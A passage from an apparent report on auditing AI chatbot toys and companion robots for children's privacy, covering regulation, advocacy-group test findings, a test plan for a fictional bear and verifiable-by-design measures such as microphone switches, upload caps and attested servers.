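Some commenters told the FTC that a rule covering all data derived from a voice could interfere with connected toys and with speech apps for children with disabilities, and the agency narrowed its proposal. The Toy Association, the American toy industry's trade body, said that requiring written assurances from suppliers would be unduly burdensome. The FTC kept the requirement but said that an email or a supplier's published terms could be enough. kidSAFE, one of the approved programmes, warned that the new security requirements could push small companies "over the edge financially". The FTC noted that kidSAFE had offered no evidence for this.

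California's ban has caused a similar split. The California Legislature's analysis lists the advocacy group Children Now as the ban's sponsor and the California Retailers Association among its opponents. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026) bases much of its case on the death of a 14-year-old who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, so it is more about what chatbots say than what toys record. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban would deny children beneficial technology and discourage investment.

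Considering only privacy, the objection is partly right, because the ban treats a toy that keeps nothing the same as one that keeps everything. The advocates have the better argument about deletion, because the exception for children's audio depends on companies deleting recordings immediately, and neither parents nor outside auditors can confirm that they do. The FTC could keep the exception but require companies that use it to have an independent tester check deletion on their servers. The test would cost small makers money, but a toy that never uploads audio wouldn't need it.

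## Auditing talking toys and companion robots for children

Most of the tests for smart speakers also work on an AI toy, but the auditor usually has less evidence to work with. An Echo lights up and adds an entry to its log when it activates. A toy may have no light that reliably shows when it is recording, and its app may give parents little information about what the toy picked up.

Toys also pick up different information than smart speakers do. People mostly give a speaker short commands, while an AI toy holds open-ended conversations and asks questions, so a child may tell it about a quarrel at home. Some toys have cameras and recognise faces. Visiting friends also talk near the toy, and their parents usually haven't agreed to any data collection.

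Most of the evidence below comes from advocacy groups. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer organisation, tested three AI toys in 2025 and seven in 2026. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, also tested three. Both groups want tighter limits on these products, and much of their testing was about what the toys say to children. PIRG's 2025 report and Common Sense Media's assessment base their findings about recording on testers' observations and the makers' own policies, and give no hourly rates, so they are good evidence of what a toy can do but poor evidence of how often it does it.

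### When the toy listens

The auditor first finds out what makes the toy start recording. For Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG bought four toys. One of them, Robot MINI, couldn't stay online long enough to test. The other three all listened differently:

| Toy | When it records | What parents can see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy ($99) | While someone holds down a button in its paw | Nothing about the child's use |
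| Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a screen ($199) | After "Hey Miko" or "Hello Miko", until ten seconds after the person stops speaking | A summary of activities, without transcripts |
| Grok, a plush rocket from Curio ($99) | Whenever it is on | Full transcripts |

Curio's Grok, which is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name, surprised the testers by joining in nearby conversations, once to comment on another toy. These interruptions show that Grok processed speech meant for someone else. It may process just as much when it stays silent, so counting interruptions could understate how much speech the toy processes.

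Grok has no wake word, so a misactivation rate would be meaningless. The auditor can instead test whether Grok stops listening when switched off, and whether a parent would learn from the box that it listens whenever it is on.

In normal operation, Miko 3 records for an extra ten seconds after each question. If a child asks 30 separate questions in an afternoon, that adds five minutes of recording, which may include a friend's reply or a parent on the phone. To measure this period, the auditor can play a question, then a different invented word at 5, 9, 11 and 15 seconds after the question ends. Miko 3 displays its interpretation of each request on its screen, which helps the auditor identify what it picked up.

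Murray and colleagues call push-to-talk the safest of the three designs because it gives the user the most control, but they add that users still have to trust the company not to record at other times. An auditor can test some of this by talking beside Kumma for an hour without touching its paw, then comparing the bear's network traffic with that from an hour of silence. A clock-signal probe could also help, since a push-to-talk bear's microphone does not need to run between presses.

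Push-to-talk toys are older than today's chatbots. In 2015, Mattel's Hello Barbie recorded while a child held down its belt buckle, and sent the recording to a server that chose one of thousands of scripted replies. The button limited when the doll recorded, but not how long anyone kept what the child had said. The doll could bring up details from a conversation weeks later. Mattel eventually withdrew it after a backlash over privacy and hacking.

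In PIRG's 2026 tests, Grok still listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on, and so did the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Daily Voice reported no response from either maker.

### Noise, silence and children's voices

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers Curio's Grem, a plush toy called Bondu, and Miko 3. The testers used accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They found that toys activated in response to non-speech sounds, reacted to conversations meant for someone else, and sometimes ignored a person speaking to them. The assessment doesn't give the number of activations or say which toy made which mistake.

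Schönherr and colleagues, by contrast, played about six hours of noise to smart speakers without activating any of them. AI toys may be more sensitive, but we can't tell by how much without a count from the toy tests. An auditor should therefore play toys a long recording of slamming doors, falling blocks and musical toys, as well as speech.

A toy may talk in a silent room without having heard anything. When a tester ignored Bondu, it sent several follow-up messages to restart the conversation. The auditor can find out how long the toy waits before doing this and exclude those messages from the count. The auditor can also test each toy in its own room, since one toy's speech could activate another.

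Miko's chief growth officer, Ritvik Sharma, called the assessment's description of Miko 3 "factually inaccurate" and said the company couldn't reproduce any of the behaviours it reported. Common Sense Media recorded its Miko 3 sessions, so it has some evidence for its account. Chatbots also vary their answers, so an attempt to repeat a conversation can fail even if the original report was right. Activations are easier to check because an auditor can publish the sound file, volume and software version, and the maker can play the same file to its own toy.

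Common Sense Media notes that speech recognition can perform differently for children who are still learning to pronounce words. If a toy misses a child's "Hey Miko", the maker may be tempted to lower the detection threshold, which would cause more misactivations. Errors can also occur after a successful detection. Murray and colleagues found that Miko 3 sometimes mistook its own name for "CS GO", a violent video game, and started talking about the game.

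University of Cambridge researchers also observed 14 children and their parents with Gabbo, a cube-shaped plush toy, and found that it couldn't always tell parent from child. A maker therefore can't safely promise to keep only the speech of the child whose parent gave consent. To test such a promise, an auditor can have one person start a conversation and another say an invented word, then search the transcript for that word.

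### Which companies receive the data

Next, the auditor lists every company that may receive a child's words. The policies that Murray and colleagues examined differed a great deal:

| | Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Azure Cognitive Services and Kids Web Services | Game developers, service providers, business partners, affiliates and advertising partners, none of them named | No information found |
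| Retention | Audio deleted promptly; transcripts kept for 90 days unless a parent deletes them sooner | Biometric data kept for up to three years | No information found |

FoloToy's bear, Kumma, had the narrowest listening mode but came with the least information about what happens to recordings, while Grok had the broadest listening mode and came with the most information. A parent who compared only how the toys listen would choose Kumma, without learning who receives a recording after the child presses its paw. FoloToy also let the testers start talking to Kumma without asking for a parent's consent.

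Curio states that it retains "zero audio data". Murray and colleagues thought that recordings probably still leave the toy, because Curio uses another company's service to turn speech into text. An auditor could test this without decrypting anything. They would ask Curio's toy Grok a short question, then one that takes 20 seconds longer to say, and compare the sizes of the uploads. At 23 kilobits a second, the rate that the LeakyPick detector looked for, the longer question would add about 58 KB if the toy sends audio. A transcript of those 20 seconds would add only about 260 bytes.

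Curio's promise is about what Curio keeps, so it could be true even if Grok uploads audio. The auditor would have to ask the transcription company separately whether it keeps a copy.

Which companies receive data from Kumma, FoloToy's talking bear, depends on a setting. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but the owner could choose another model, such as one from Mistral, on FoloToy's website. An auditor who tested only the default would miss the other possible recipients. Recording the bear's network traffic may not reveal who supplies the model, because the bear could send everything to FoloToy's server, which would then pass it on.

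Loona, a robot pet on wheels, uses OpenAI's technology, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). But suppliers sometimes don't seem to know whether a toy uses their service. After PIRG tested a talking bunny from Alilo in December 2025, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and was investigating whether the company was using its service, Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025) reported. The auditor should therefore ask both the toy maker and the supposed supplier whether the toy uses the supplier's service, and note any disagreement.

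The list of recipients can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its 2025 findings on Kumma's sexual conversations, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* (Combs, 2025) reports that FoloToy later changed Kumma after an internal safety audit. In PIRG's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations. But a toy maker that switches models to improve a toy's answers may also be sending children's words to a new company, so the auditor has to check the recipients again after any such change.

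### Testing the companion app

Many toys need a phone app, which can collect data that the toy itself can't. A widely reported June 2026 study by Cybernews, an online cybersecurity publication, examined ten of these apps on Android and found trackers in seven (Amir, 2026, *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users*). Half of the permissions the apps declared were "dangerous", and all ten asked for precise location.

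Android labels a permission "dangerous" if it gives access to private data or sensitive functions, such as the microphone. The label doesn't mean that an app misused the permission. The location requests can also have an innocent reason, because some toys connect to a phone over Bluetooth, and before Android 12 an app generally needed location permission to search for nearby Bluetooth devices.

A tracker in an app's code also indicates only what the app could send. And with only ten apps in the Cybernews sample, finding trackers in seven would be consistent with a true share of apps with trackers from about 35% to 93%, even if the ten had been picked at random.

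An auditor can find out much more by running the app on a test phone:

1. Refuse every permission and see which functions of the toy stop working.
2. Grant the permissions one at a time, and withdraw each one after setup to see whether the toy still needs it.
3. Decrypt the app's traffic where possible, and record which companies receive the child's name, birthday, location or device identifiers.
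4. Repeat the test with analytics and advertising switched off, if the app offers that choice.

The maker has little justification for collecting the phone's location if the toy works just as well without it. An auditor who finds that an advertising company receives the child's birthday has evidence of sharing and doesn't need to guess what a tracker might do.

The app is often the only log available to parents, and it may be wrong. Murray and colleagues used Miko 3 for more than an hour in one week, but the app reported 19 minutes. They found Curio's transcripts reasonably accurate. Common Sense Media found that the transcripts shown to parents were missing words without explanation, and that "real-time" alerts about risky conversations arrived late. It did not report how many words were missing, but an auditor could measure this by asking the toy numbered questions, as for a speaker's activity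 log.

Settings in the app may not control the toy. Murray and colleagues paid for Miko's premium subscription and set a daily limit of 30 minutes, with a break reminder every 15. The robot kept going and gave no reminders, because the limit applied only to a children's area in the phone app. An auditor who checked only the app would have recorded the limit as working. An auditor could make the same mistake with a switch for saving recordings, and so has to check the toy's behaviour after changing each setting.

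### Data that strangers can reach

A maker can keep its promise not to sell or share recordings and still expose them through poor security. To set up Kumma, PIRG's testers had to connect to the bear's unsecured wireless hotspot, and Windows warned them that other people might be able to see what they sent. The testers didn't report any interception of data.

Mozilla Foundation (2025) published 7ASecurity's security tests of ten connected toys. Only two, the Miko Mini and the Emo Robot, were companion robots. The others included children's smartwatches, an audio player and a phone-controlled paper aeroplane. The testers found ways to obtain names, birth dates, phone numbers and locations, and to control a toy from within Bluetooth range, according to Axios' *Your kid's holiday toy could be a listening device, report says* (2025). 7ASecurity chose popular products, so its results can't be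 used to estimate how many AI toys have such flaws.

To test whether conversations stored online are protected from other customers, an auditor can set up two parent accounts, each with its own toy. While signed in to the first account, they try to open a transcript from the second, for example by changing the transcript's number in the web address. If it opens, any customer may be able to read other families' conversations. The auditor should try this only with accounts they own, and report any flaw to the maker before publishing it.

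### Cameras and robots that move

Ropet claims that its Minor Mode stops the toy from taking new photos. Daily Voice reported that during PIRG's 2026 tests, the toy unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, including while Minor Mode was on. One such photo is enough to refute the claim, but it doesn't show how often the mode fails or whether every unit has the fault.

An auditor could put a card with a new number in front of the camera every ten minutes, so that any photo in the app would show roughly when the toy took it. The auditor would run the test for a day with Minor Mode on and another with it off, and restart the toy several times in between, in case a restart resets the mode.

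The Miko 3 has a camera and face recognition, and its policy allows it to collect information about a child's "emotional states". A robot recognises its owner by comparing the faces it sees with a stored one, so it may also process a visitor's face before finding no match. To test whether the robot keeps anything from a visitor's face, the auditor can introduce it to an adult volunteer who hasn't registered, then bring the volunteer back a week later. If the robot treats them as someone it has met, it has kept something about them. If it doesn't, the auditor still has to ask for the volunteer's data, because the robot may have kept some without showing it.

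Robots that move around the house can collect much more than conversation. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) describes how home devices have become a continuous source of evidence for legal disputes. An auditor should therefore measure what a robot sends while nobody is using it, for at least a day in its dock and a day moving around. A robot that sends data to its maker every five minutes does so 288 times a day, and the regular interval makes these transmissions easy to find even when the auditor can't decrypt them.

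To test whether those uploads contain images, the auditor can switch the room's lights on and off at random times. A picture of a dark room usually compresses to a smaller file than a picture of a bright, cluttered one. If the uploads repeatedly shrink in the dark while the robot stays in place, they probably include pictures. Uploads containing only a description, such as "two children on the sofa", would not shrink this way.

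### Asking for what the maker has stored

The last step is to ask the company for the data it holds, though getting an answer is often difficult. When University of Basel researchers examined 12 smart toys in 2024, most of their access requests went unanswered. An auditor can't tell from an unanswered request what the company has stored, but can conclude that the family can't rely on its right of access to find out.

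Two US senators wrote to six companies in December 2025 about AI toys and children's data. In February 2026, they wrote to Curio again to ask for "clarification and additional information" (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026).

If a company does reply, the auditor can run the deletion test described earlier, scheduled to match the maker's promises. For Grok, an audio file in the first response would contradict the promise of "zero audio data". The transcript should be gone after 90 days, or sooner if a parent deletes it.

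Testing whether a toy can recall a conversation doesn't show whether its maker keeps a record of it. Miko 3 couldn't repeat a tester's favourite colour immediately after hearing it, yet Miko's policy allows the company to use transcripts to improve its voice recognition.

PIRG found no policy for FoloToy's Kumma bear that specified who receives the data or how long it is kept. A family could write to FoloToy, but asking the language model's supplier may be pointless, because that company might receive the text under FoloToy's account and be unable to tell which child said it.

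Common Sense Media writes that deletion is "often incomplete or impossible", but doesn't describe a deletion test on any of its three toys. The concern is reasonable, and many parents share it. In the group's poll, 42% wanted an AI toy to save no data, 27% would accept storage if they could view and delete the data, and 19% would accept it only if the data stayed on the device.

### An audit plan for Bruno

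Bruno, the fictional bear, is supposed to record for only ten seconds after "Hey Bruno", and its maker promises to delete audio within a day and share nothing with advertisers. To test these claims, the auditor buys four bears from different shops without telling the maker. Buying from shops may become harder now that Amazon is removing many AI toys (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*). If only the maker's website still sells Bruno, a friend can place the order so that the maker doesn't recognize the auditor.

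The auditor tests the toy with recorded speech instead of live children so that no child hears its answers. Common Sense Media rated 27% of the responses in its tests as inappropriate for children, and two of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 tests gave sexually explicit answers.

But the recorded voices belong to real children, and playing them to Bruno may send them to its maker and suppliers. The parents have to agree to this specifically, because permission to use the recordings for research may not cover it. The auditor could use synthetic children's voices for most of the test, after checking with a smaller set of real recordings that Bruno reacts the same way to both.

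Before the main tests, the auditor sets a traffic threshold for each bear, as for a smart speaker. The auditor also plays 100 recordings of "Hey Bruno" in children's voices. If Bruno responds to fewer than 90, the auditor should report this beside the misactivation rate, because a bear that often misses its wake phrase may also misactivate less.

The criteria are fixed before testing begins:

| Test | Time for each bear | Bruno fails if |
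|---|---|---|
| Silent room, first week | 168 hours | A transcript of speech appears, although nobody has spoken |
| Household noise without speech | 24 hours | A noise activates a bear, and does so again when replayed |
| Speech without the wake word | 55 hours (220 in total) | The four bears have more than two misactivations between them |
| Questions followed by an invented word 15 seconds after "Hey Bruno" | 2.5 hours (300 questions in total) | Any of the invented words turns up in a transcript, a reply or the stored data |
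| Speech with the microphone switched off | 10 hours | A bear activates |
| Silent room, second week | 168 hours | The bears upload stored speech from the earlier tests |
| Deletion | Two days after a test recording | The audio still plays in the app, or the maker includes it in its response to an access request |
| Advertising | Throughout | A bear or its app sends data to an advertising company |

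The tests up to the second silent week take about 18 days if all four bears run at the same time. The access requests may take another month or more.

The 220 hours of audio in the third test contain no repeated speech. Half is children talking and playing, and half is adult conversation and television. A different quarter of the audio is played to each bear. If Bruno misactivates no more than twice in total, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it does so less than once a week in a home with 35 hours of similar speech a week. Allowing two misactivations makes the test fairer to a good toy. A bear that misactivates once every four weeks would pass about 79% of the time, compared with 47% for a 105-hour test that allowed none.

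The auditor reports the children's half separately because Bruno's detector may work differently on their voices. If there are no misactivations in those 110 hours, the weekly limit holds for children's speech on its own. If there is one, the upper bound rises to about 1.5 misactivations a week. If all the misactivations come from the same bear, the auditor buys more units to check whether that bear was faulty.

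The auditor set this limit of one misactivation a week because Bruno's maker didn't promise a rate. The auditor should also report whether Bruno misactivated at all, since the maker's promise, read strictly, doesn't allow any misactivations.

For the 15-second test, the auditor needs to see or hear the invented word itself. An upload still running after 15 seconds is suspicious, but Bruno may be slow to send what it recorded earlier. If none of the 300 words turns up, and the test could have detected them, Bruno probably exceeds its time limit in fewer than 1% of conversations.

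If Bruno's background traffic is heavy enough to hide a short recording, and the app has no transcripts, a count of zero misactivations means little. The auditor should mark that test as inconclusive and ask the maker for a way to read the traffic. The deletion test is also inconclusive if the company doesn't answer the access request.

The basic plan also leaves out advertising that happens between companies' servers. The planted-interest experiment described earlier needs around 60 accounts in each group. At $99 each, 120 Kumma bears would cost nearly $12,000, more than many consumer groups could spend on one toy. An auditor with a smaller budget can test the direct connections and ask to see the maker's contracts with suppliers.

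## Designing toys and robots whose limits outsiders can verify

Some of the tests planned for Bruno, the fictional bear, may be inconclusive. The auditor may be unable to read the bear's traffic, and no outside test can confirm that the maker deletes audio within a day. Bruno's maker could remove much of this uncertainty by designing the bear so that outsiders can check it.

### A switch and a light

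The simplest measure is a mechanical switch in the wire that powers the microphone. When the switch is open, no software can turn the microphone back on. An auditor can confirm this by opening a toy bear, following the wire and measuring the voltage at the microphone. The auditor should also check the microphone's data line for a signal, because some chips can draw enough current through their data connections to keep working.

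When such a switch is set to off, this microphone is off, even if the maker is deceptive. But the switch doesn't limit what Bruno records while the microphone is on, and the bear could contain an undisclosed second microphone. The auditor therefore looks for other parts that can pick up sound, including the loudspeaker, which can work as a crude microphone.

The maker could also put the switch in Bruno's paw, so that the microphone has power only while a child presses it. The bear would then need no wake word. It could still record by accident if the switch jammed or the bear lay on its paw, but a timer circuit could cut the power after 30 seconds. Parents would lose hands-free use. For assistants that follow conversations, Zhu and Callison-Burch report that letting the user start the assistant led to one-fifth as many activations as leaving it always active, though users may not know when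 they need help.

A light wired to the microphone's power supply shows when the microphone has power, unless the light has failed or somebody has covered it. The light has to depend on the power itself. On some older MacBooks, the camera light depended on the sensor's standby signal instead. In 2013, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reprogrammed the camera to ignore that signal and filmed with the light off.

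On an always-listening device, a light wired this way would never turn off, because the microphone always has power. Bruno's maker could solve this with two circuits. A small chip with its own microphone would listen for "Hey Bruno", and its only output would be a wire that turns on the main microphone and the light together. Because a single wire can carry sound as rapid pulses, it would also need a filter that passes only slow changes.

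This design prevents the main processor from recording while the light is off. Misactivations could still happen, but they would turn on the light. The main microphone starts too late to record the wake word, so the cloud couldn't verify it and the small chip would have to reject false alarms by itself.

### Keeping speech inside the toy

If Bruno ran its speech recognition and language model inside the bear and had no radio, it couldn't upload anything. An auditor could confirm this by opening the bear and finding no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile chip. That is much easier than proving a connected toy never uploads speech. Bruno could still save recordings in its memory, where a repairer or second-hand buyer might find them. The auditor would therefore copy the memory after a test and search it.

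Most makers will want their toys to connect to the internet, if only for updates. That connection weakens a promise of on-device processing, because the toy can process speech locally and still upload a copy.

Designs that use both the device and a server are harder still for owners to understand. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that Apple's AI software on macOS 15.4 rewrote text on the computer but sent it to a server for a summary. The software made this choice without telling the user, and it had no local-only setting. Bruno should have a local-only setting, which an auditor could test by switching it on, talking to the bear and checking for uploads.

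### Messages that auditors can read

If Bruno does use a server, its maker can publish a fixed message format that lists every field with its length and meaning. A message might contain only the software version, the time and up to ten seconds of audio. The auditor then needs a way to decrypt the messages and compare them with the published format.

Bruno should save the keys for all its connections for a week and release them to the owner through a cable. The auditor records the encrypted traffic first and collects the keys afterwards, when the bear can no longer change what it sent. Any message that the keys don't open, and any field with unexplained contents, counts as a failure. A special audit mode would be a poor substitute, because the bear's software could behave differently while the mode was on.

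A thief who had recorded the traffic and then stole the bear could use the saved keys to read a week of conversations. The maker can reduce this risk by requiring the parent's password to export the keys and by erasing them on schedule.

Readable messages would also make automated checks more practical. Given Bruno's keys and a transcript of the toy's audio, a tool like AudAgent, by Zheng and colleagues, could at least check what the toy sends to its first server.

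A fixed format makes it hard, but not impossible, to send undeclared data. A deceptive maker could hide information in tiny changes to the audio or in the timing of messages. The auditor also learns nothing about what the server does with the messages.

### A daily data budget

A limit on the total size of uploads gives families some protection even when nobody is reading the messages. Suppose that a child talks to Bruno for 20 minutes a day and the bear sends speech at 3 KB a second. It needs

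20 × 60 × 3 KB = 3.6 MB

If it recorded for all 14 hours that a family was awake, it would need

14 × 3,600 × 3 KB ≈ 151 MB

A daily cap of 3.6 MB would therefore block nearly all of the longer recording. If the child had used 15 minutes of the allowance, at most five minutes of other speech could leave the home at that quality. The cap limits only uploads, so Bruno could still download answers and updates.

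However, the cap limits bytes, not minutes, and compressed speech can take up much less space. Opus, a widely used audio format, works at rates as low as 0.75 KB a second, and a text transcript is far smaller. The table uses the speech rate from the television tests, 131 words a minute.

| What Bruno sends | Rate | Size of 14 hours | Amount that fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio at the planned quality | 3 KB/s | 151 MB | 20 minutes |
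| Heavily compressed audio | 0.75 KB/s | 38 MB | 80 minutes |
| Transcript | 13.1 bytes/s | 0.7 MB | 76 hours |

The cap is large enough to fit five transcripts of the whole day. Transcripts are also hard to spot in encrypted traffic, so the auditor must be able to read the messages as well as limit their size.

If Bruno's own software enforces the upload cap, outsiders have to trust the maker, so the home's router or another device outside the maker's control should enforce it. Unused allowance shouldn't carry over. If it did, a bear left on a shelf for a month could upload ten hours of speech at once.

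The auditor can also set a maximum expected upload for each activation. Ten seconds of speech takes 30 KB, so if Bruno's light comes on 12 times in a day, uploads well above 360 KB that day need an explanation.

### Declared data flows: Peekaboo

A device in the home can check the contents of uploads as well as their size. *Peekaboo* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a hub that sits between a home's devices and the internet. Developers give the hub a manifest rather than a program of their own. The manifest is a short text file that declares what data will leave the home, under what conditions and where it will go.

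The manifest connects ready-made steps, called operators, from a fixed set of 16. For a video doorbell, the steps could be:

1. *push*: receive an image from the camera when something moves
2. *detect*: find the faces in it
3. *select*: crop the image to the faces
4. *post*: send the faces to the named server.

The hub runs these steps itself and blocks everything the manifest doesn't declare. Because the operators are open source and have known effects, an auditor can learn what an app sends by reading a few lines. The hub can also turn the manifest into a plain-language label, stop uploads at certain hours or make an app collect data less often.

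Jin and colleagues wrote 68 manifests covering more than 200 possible uses of smart-home devices. In 65 of them, the hub could reduce the data before it left the home. The other three, including one for an app that measures lung function through a microphone, always needed raw data.

For a voice assistant, the hub kept only the parts of a recording that contained speech and slightly changed their pitch and tempo to disguise the speaker. In a test with six speakers, this cut the accuracy of Microsoft's speaker recognition from 100% to 27.7%, where guessing would give about 17%. The word recognition error rate rose from 9.27% to 11.88%, and the processing added about a tenth of a second to sending a ten-second clip. This would be useful for Bruno, but it would not hide private information in the words themselves, such as "My dad is in hospital."

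The hub's label for this app reads, in part, "When the microphone detects a trigger phrase". As with Amazon's promise about uploads, the condition depends on detection, so an upload caused by a misactivation would comply with the manifest. Peekaboo can rule out undeclared uploads, but someone still has to measure how often the declared trigger fires by mistake.

Peekaboo also works only if the hub is honest and every device sends its data through it. Jin and colleagues expected companies such as Apple or Google to make the hub. *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy hubs for smart homes, finds that existing smart-home platforms restrict the apps but not the company that runs the platform. A hub made by such a company would have the same weakness. If Google made both the speaker and the hub, the hub would be weak evidence of what Google collects. A hub from an independent maker would be better,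 but the toy maker would have to cooperate, because the hub can't crop or disguise data that the toy has already encrypted for its own server.

The published tests used a prototype with purpose-built devices, and no AI toy on sale seems to use Peekaboo. A child may also take Bruno to a grandparent's home, where there is no hub. The bear should not connect there, because the family would lose the protection without noticing.

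### Proving which software is running

A manifest covers data only until it leaves the home. To check what a server does with a recording, outsiders need to know which program the server runs. Three measures can together provide this:

- With reproducible builds, anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the same program file as the maker. They can then calculate the file's measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
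- With remote attestation, a chip in the server measures the software when it starts and signs the result with a key built into the hardware.
- A public version log lists the measurement of every approved version. The maker can add entries but can't remove any without detection.

Bruno would request the server's signed measurement and send speech only if that measurement was in the log. In the same way, the bear could prove to a parent's phone which software it was running. This would stop the maker from quietly giving one family, or one auditor, a different version. After an incident like the one with Meta's glasses, the log would also show whether the software had changed.

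Apple has built the best-known system of this kind for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a device encrypts each request so that only servers with publicly logged software can read it. Staff can't log in to the servers remotely, and only predefined, audited logs and metrics can leave them. Another company relays the requests so that Apple doesn't see the user's internet address.

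Apple publishes the program files for every version so that researchers can inspect them, but it may take up to 90 days after logging a version to do so. Until then, outsiders can see that new software exists but not necessarily what it does.

Dittmar and colleagues tested the system and confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the protocol Apple describes, but found several differences in the details. A "one-time" token, meant to authorise a single request, worked two to five times. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code. Neither flaw shows that Apple kept anyone's data, but the skipped check shows why reading source code isn't enough, especially since Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds. A log for Bruno should also cover configuration settings, since they can switch off a check without changing the program.

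Dittmar and colleagues also found no sign that answers depended on earlier requests. This result fits servers that don't keep requests, but it would look the same if the servers stored the requests without using them.

More basically, an approved program can still misuse data. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small model of such a system with two photo-processing programs, both listed in the log as approved. On 27 photographs, the programs passed the same checks and returned identical images. One also kept about 48 KB of training data per photograph, enough for the researchers to rebuild the 64 × 64-pixel input almost perfectly. Similarly, Bruno's server could return a correct transcript and also keep a voiceprint.

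This experiment didn't use Apple's servers, and it doesn't show that Apple learns from anyone's photographs. Researchers could look for such behaviour in the real system's published program files, but the work is difficult and somebody has to do it. Attestation can prove that the server runs the program an expert inspected, but not that the expert found every problem.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, called the design exceptional but noted that methods for computing on encrypted data don't yet scale to large language models. Even a perfect program therefore has to read the user's request. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the system's 2026 extension to Google's data centres, which use Intel and Nvidia chips. The extension makes the system more complicated, and users now depend on more companies. To limit this risk,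 Apple keeps a public-style ledger of the hardware and bases the attestation of critical parts on at least two independent vendors.

 The protections weren't all in place at launch, and Apple planned to phase them in over the summer.

A toy maker can prove how data is handled only as far as it controls its suppliers. If Bruno's attested server passes a transcript to an outside company's language model, the maker can't prove what happens to the transcript after that unless the company's servers are attested too.

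### Destroying keys instead of promising deletion

Bruno's maker promises to delete audio within a day, but a deletion program can miss a copy, as Amazon's allegedly did with location data. A more reliable method is to encrypt each day's recordings with a new key and destroy that key the next day. Any remaining copy, including one in a backup, then becomes unreadable.

Similarly, Apple's servers create new random keys for their data storage at every restart and never save the old ones, so data written before a restart can't be read afterward. Between restarts, Apple relies on its software to delete each request once the server has answered it.

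Destroying a key doesn't help if someone has already copied the key or the unencrypted audio, or if the maker keeps transcripts under a different key. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can by itself force a server to erase what it has read. The maker would need to combine short-lived keys with attested software that can't export them. Outsiders could then check the deletion promise by inspecting the program instead of searching every storage system for copies.

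For recordings that parents want to keep, the family's phone could hold the only decryption key. The server would store files it couldn't read, and the parents could delete them all by erasing the key. If they lost the phone without a backup of the key, they would lose the recordings too.

### Testing whether the toy needs the data

These measures can show that a toy keeps to its limits, but the limits may still allow far more collection than the toy needs. To find out how much data it needs, an auditor can remove data step by step and check whether the toy works less well.

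Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, did this with film recommendations. They used about 2,500 people's ratings, trained the system on 70% of the people and gave it only some of the ratings from the rest. They then measured the error in its predictions of other ratings, on a scale from 0.5 to 5 stars:

| Ratings used per person | Data withheld | Error, similar-users method | Error, hidden-factors method |
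|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |

Withholding 79% of the data raised the average error by only about 5% with one method and 1% with the other. But some people's recommendations became much worse. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish between two standards. If *Q* is the quality of the service and λ is the largest acceptable loss, the global standard is

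average(*Q*_full − *Q*_reduced) ≤ λ

and the per-user standard is

*Q*_full − *Q*_reduced ≤ λ for every user

A limit on the average loss can miss a large loss for one child. Suppose that moving speech recognition from a server into Bruno makes no difference to nine children, but a tenth, who has a speech impairment, gets 30 percentage points fewer good answers. The average loss is three points, which would pass a limit of five points, even though the tenth child can hardly use the bear. The maker could offer that family the option of server recognition instead of uploading every child's voice.

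An outside auditor usually can't retrain a system, but can change its inputs. Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2021), in *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance*, replace one input with the same constant value for everyone and measure how much the predictions change. If they hardly change, the system probably doesn't need that input. Because an auditor may be allowed only a limited number of queries, they also give algorithms for choosing which inputs to use them on.

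For Bruno, the auditor could enter the same birthday for every child and compare the answers. Testing one input at a time can mislead, though. If Bruno knows both a child's birthday and school year, removing either may change nothing, but removing both may leave it unable to judge the child's age. The auditor should therefore also remove data cumulatively, for example in this order:

1. sound from before the wake word
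2. the child's surname and exact birthday
3. the account identifier attached to each question
4. earlier conversations
5. the audio itself, with the bear sending text instead.

A prediction model gives a number that is easy to compare, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. The auditor needs many questions and judges who don't know which version produced each answer. Suppose that 90% of answers are good with full data and 89% with reduced data, with 400 questions for each version. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% upper bound on the loss is

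1 + 1.645 × 2.2 ≈ 4.6 points

This would satisfy a limit of five points on average. Applying the per-user standard to ten children would take about 400 questions per child for each version, or 8,000 in all.

Another limitation of the film experiment also applies to toys, because the system needed little from new users partly as a result of having already learned from everyone else's complete ratings. A toy maker might collect little from today's customers after training on data from thousands of earlier children. In *Learning To Limit Data Collection Via Scaling Laws*, Shabanian, Shanmugam and colleagues propose that developers stop collecting training data when more would bring little improvement. In *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, Tran and Fioretto (2023) instead choose which details each person needs to provide, and found that as little as 10% of the information could be enough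 for the same accuracy. Under their approach, Bruno would ask a child's age only when the reply depended on it.

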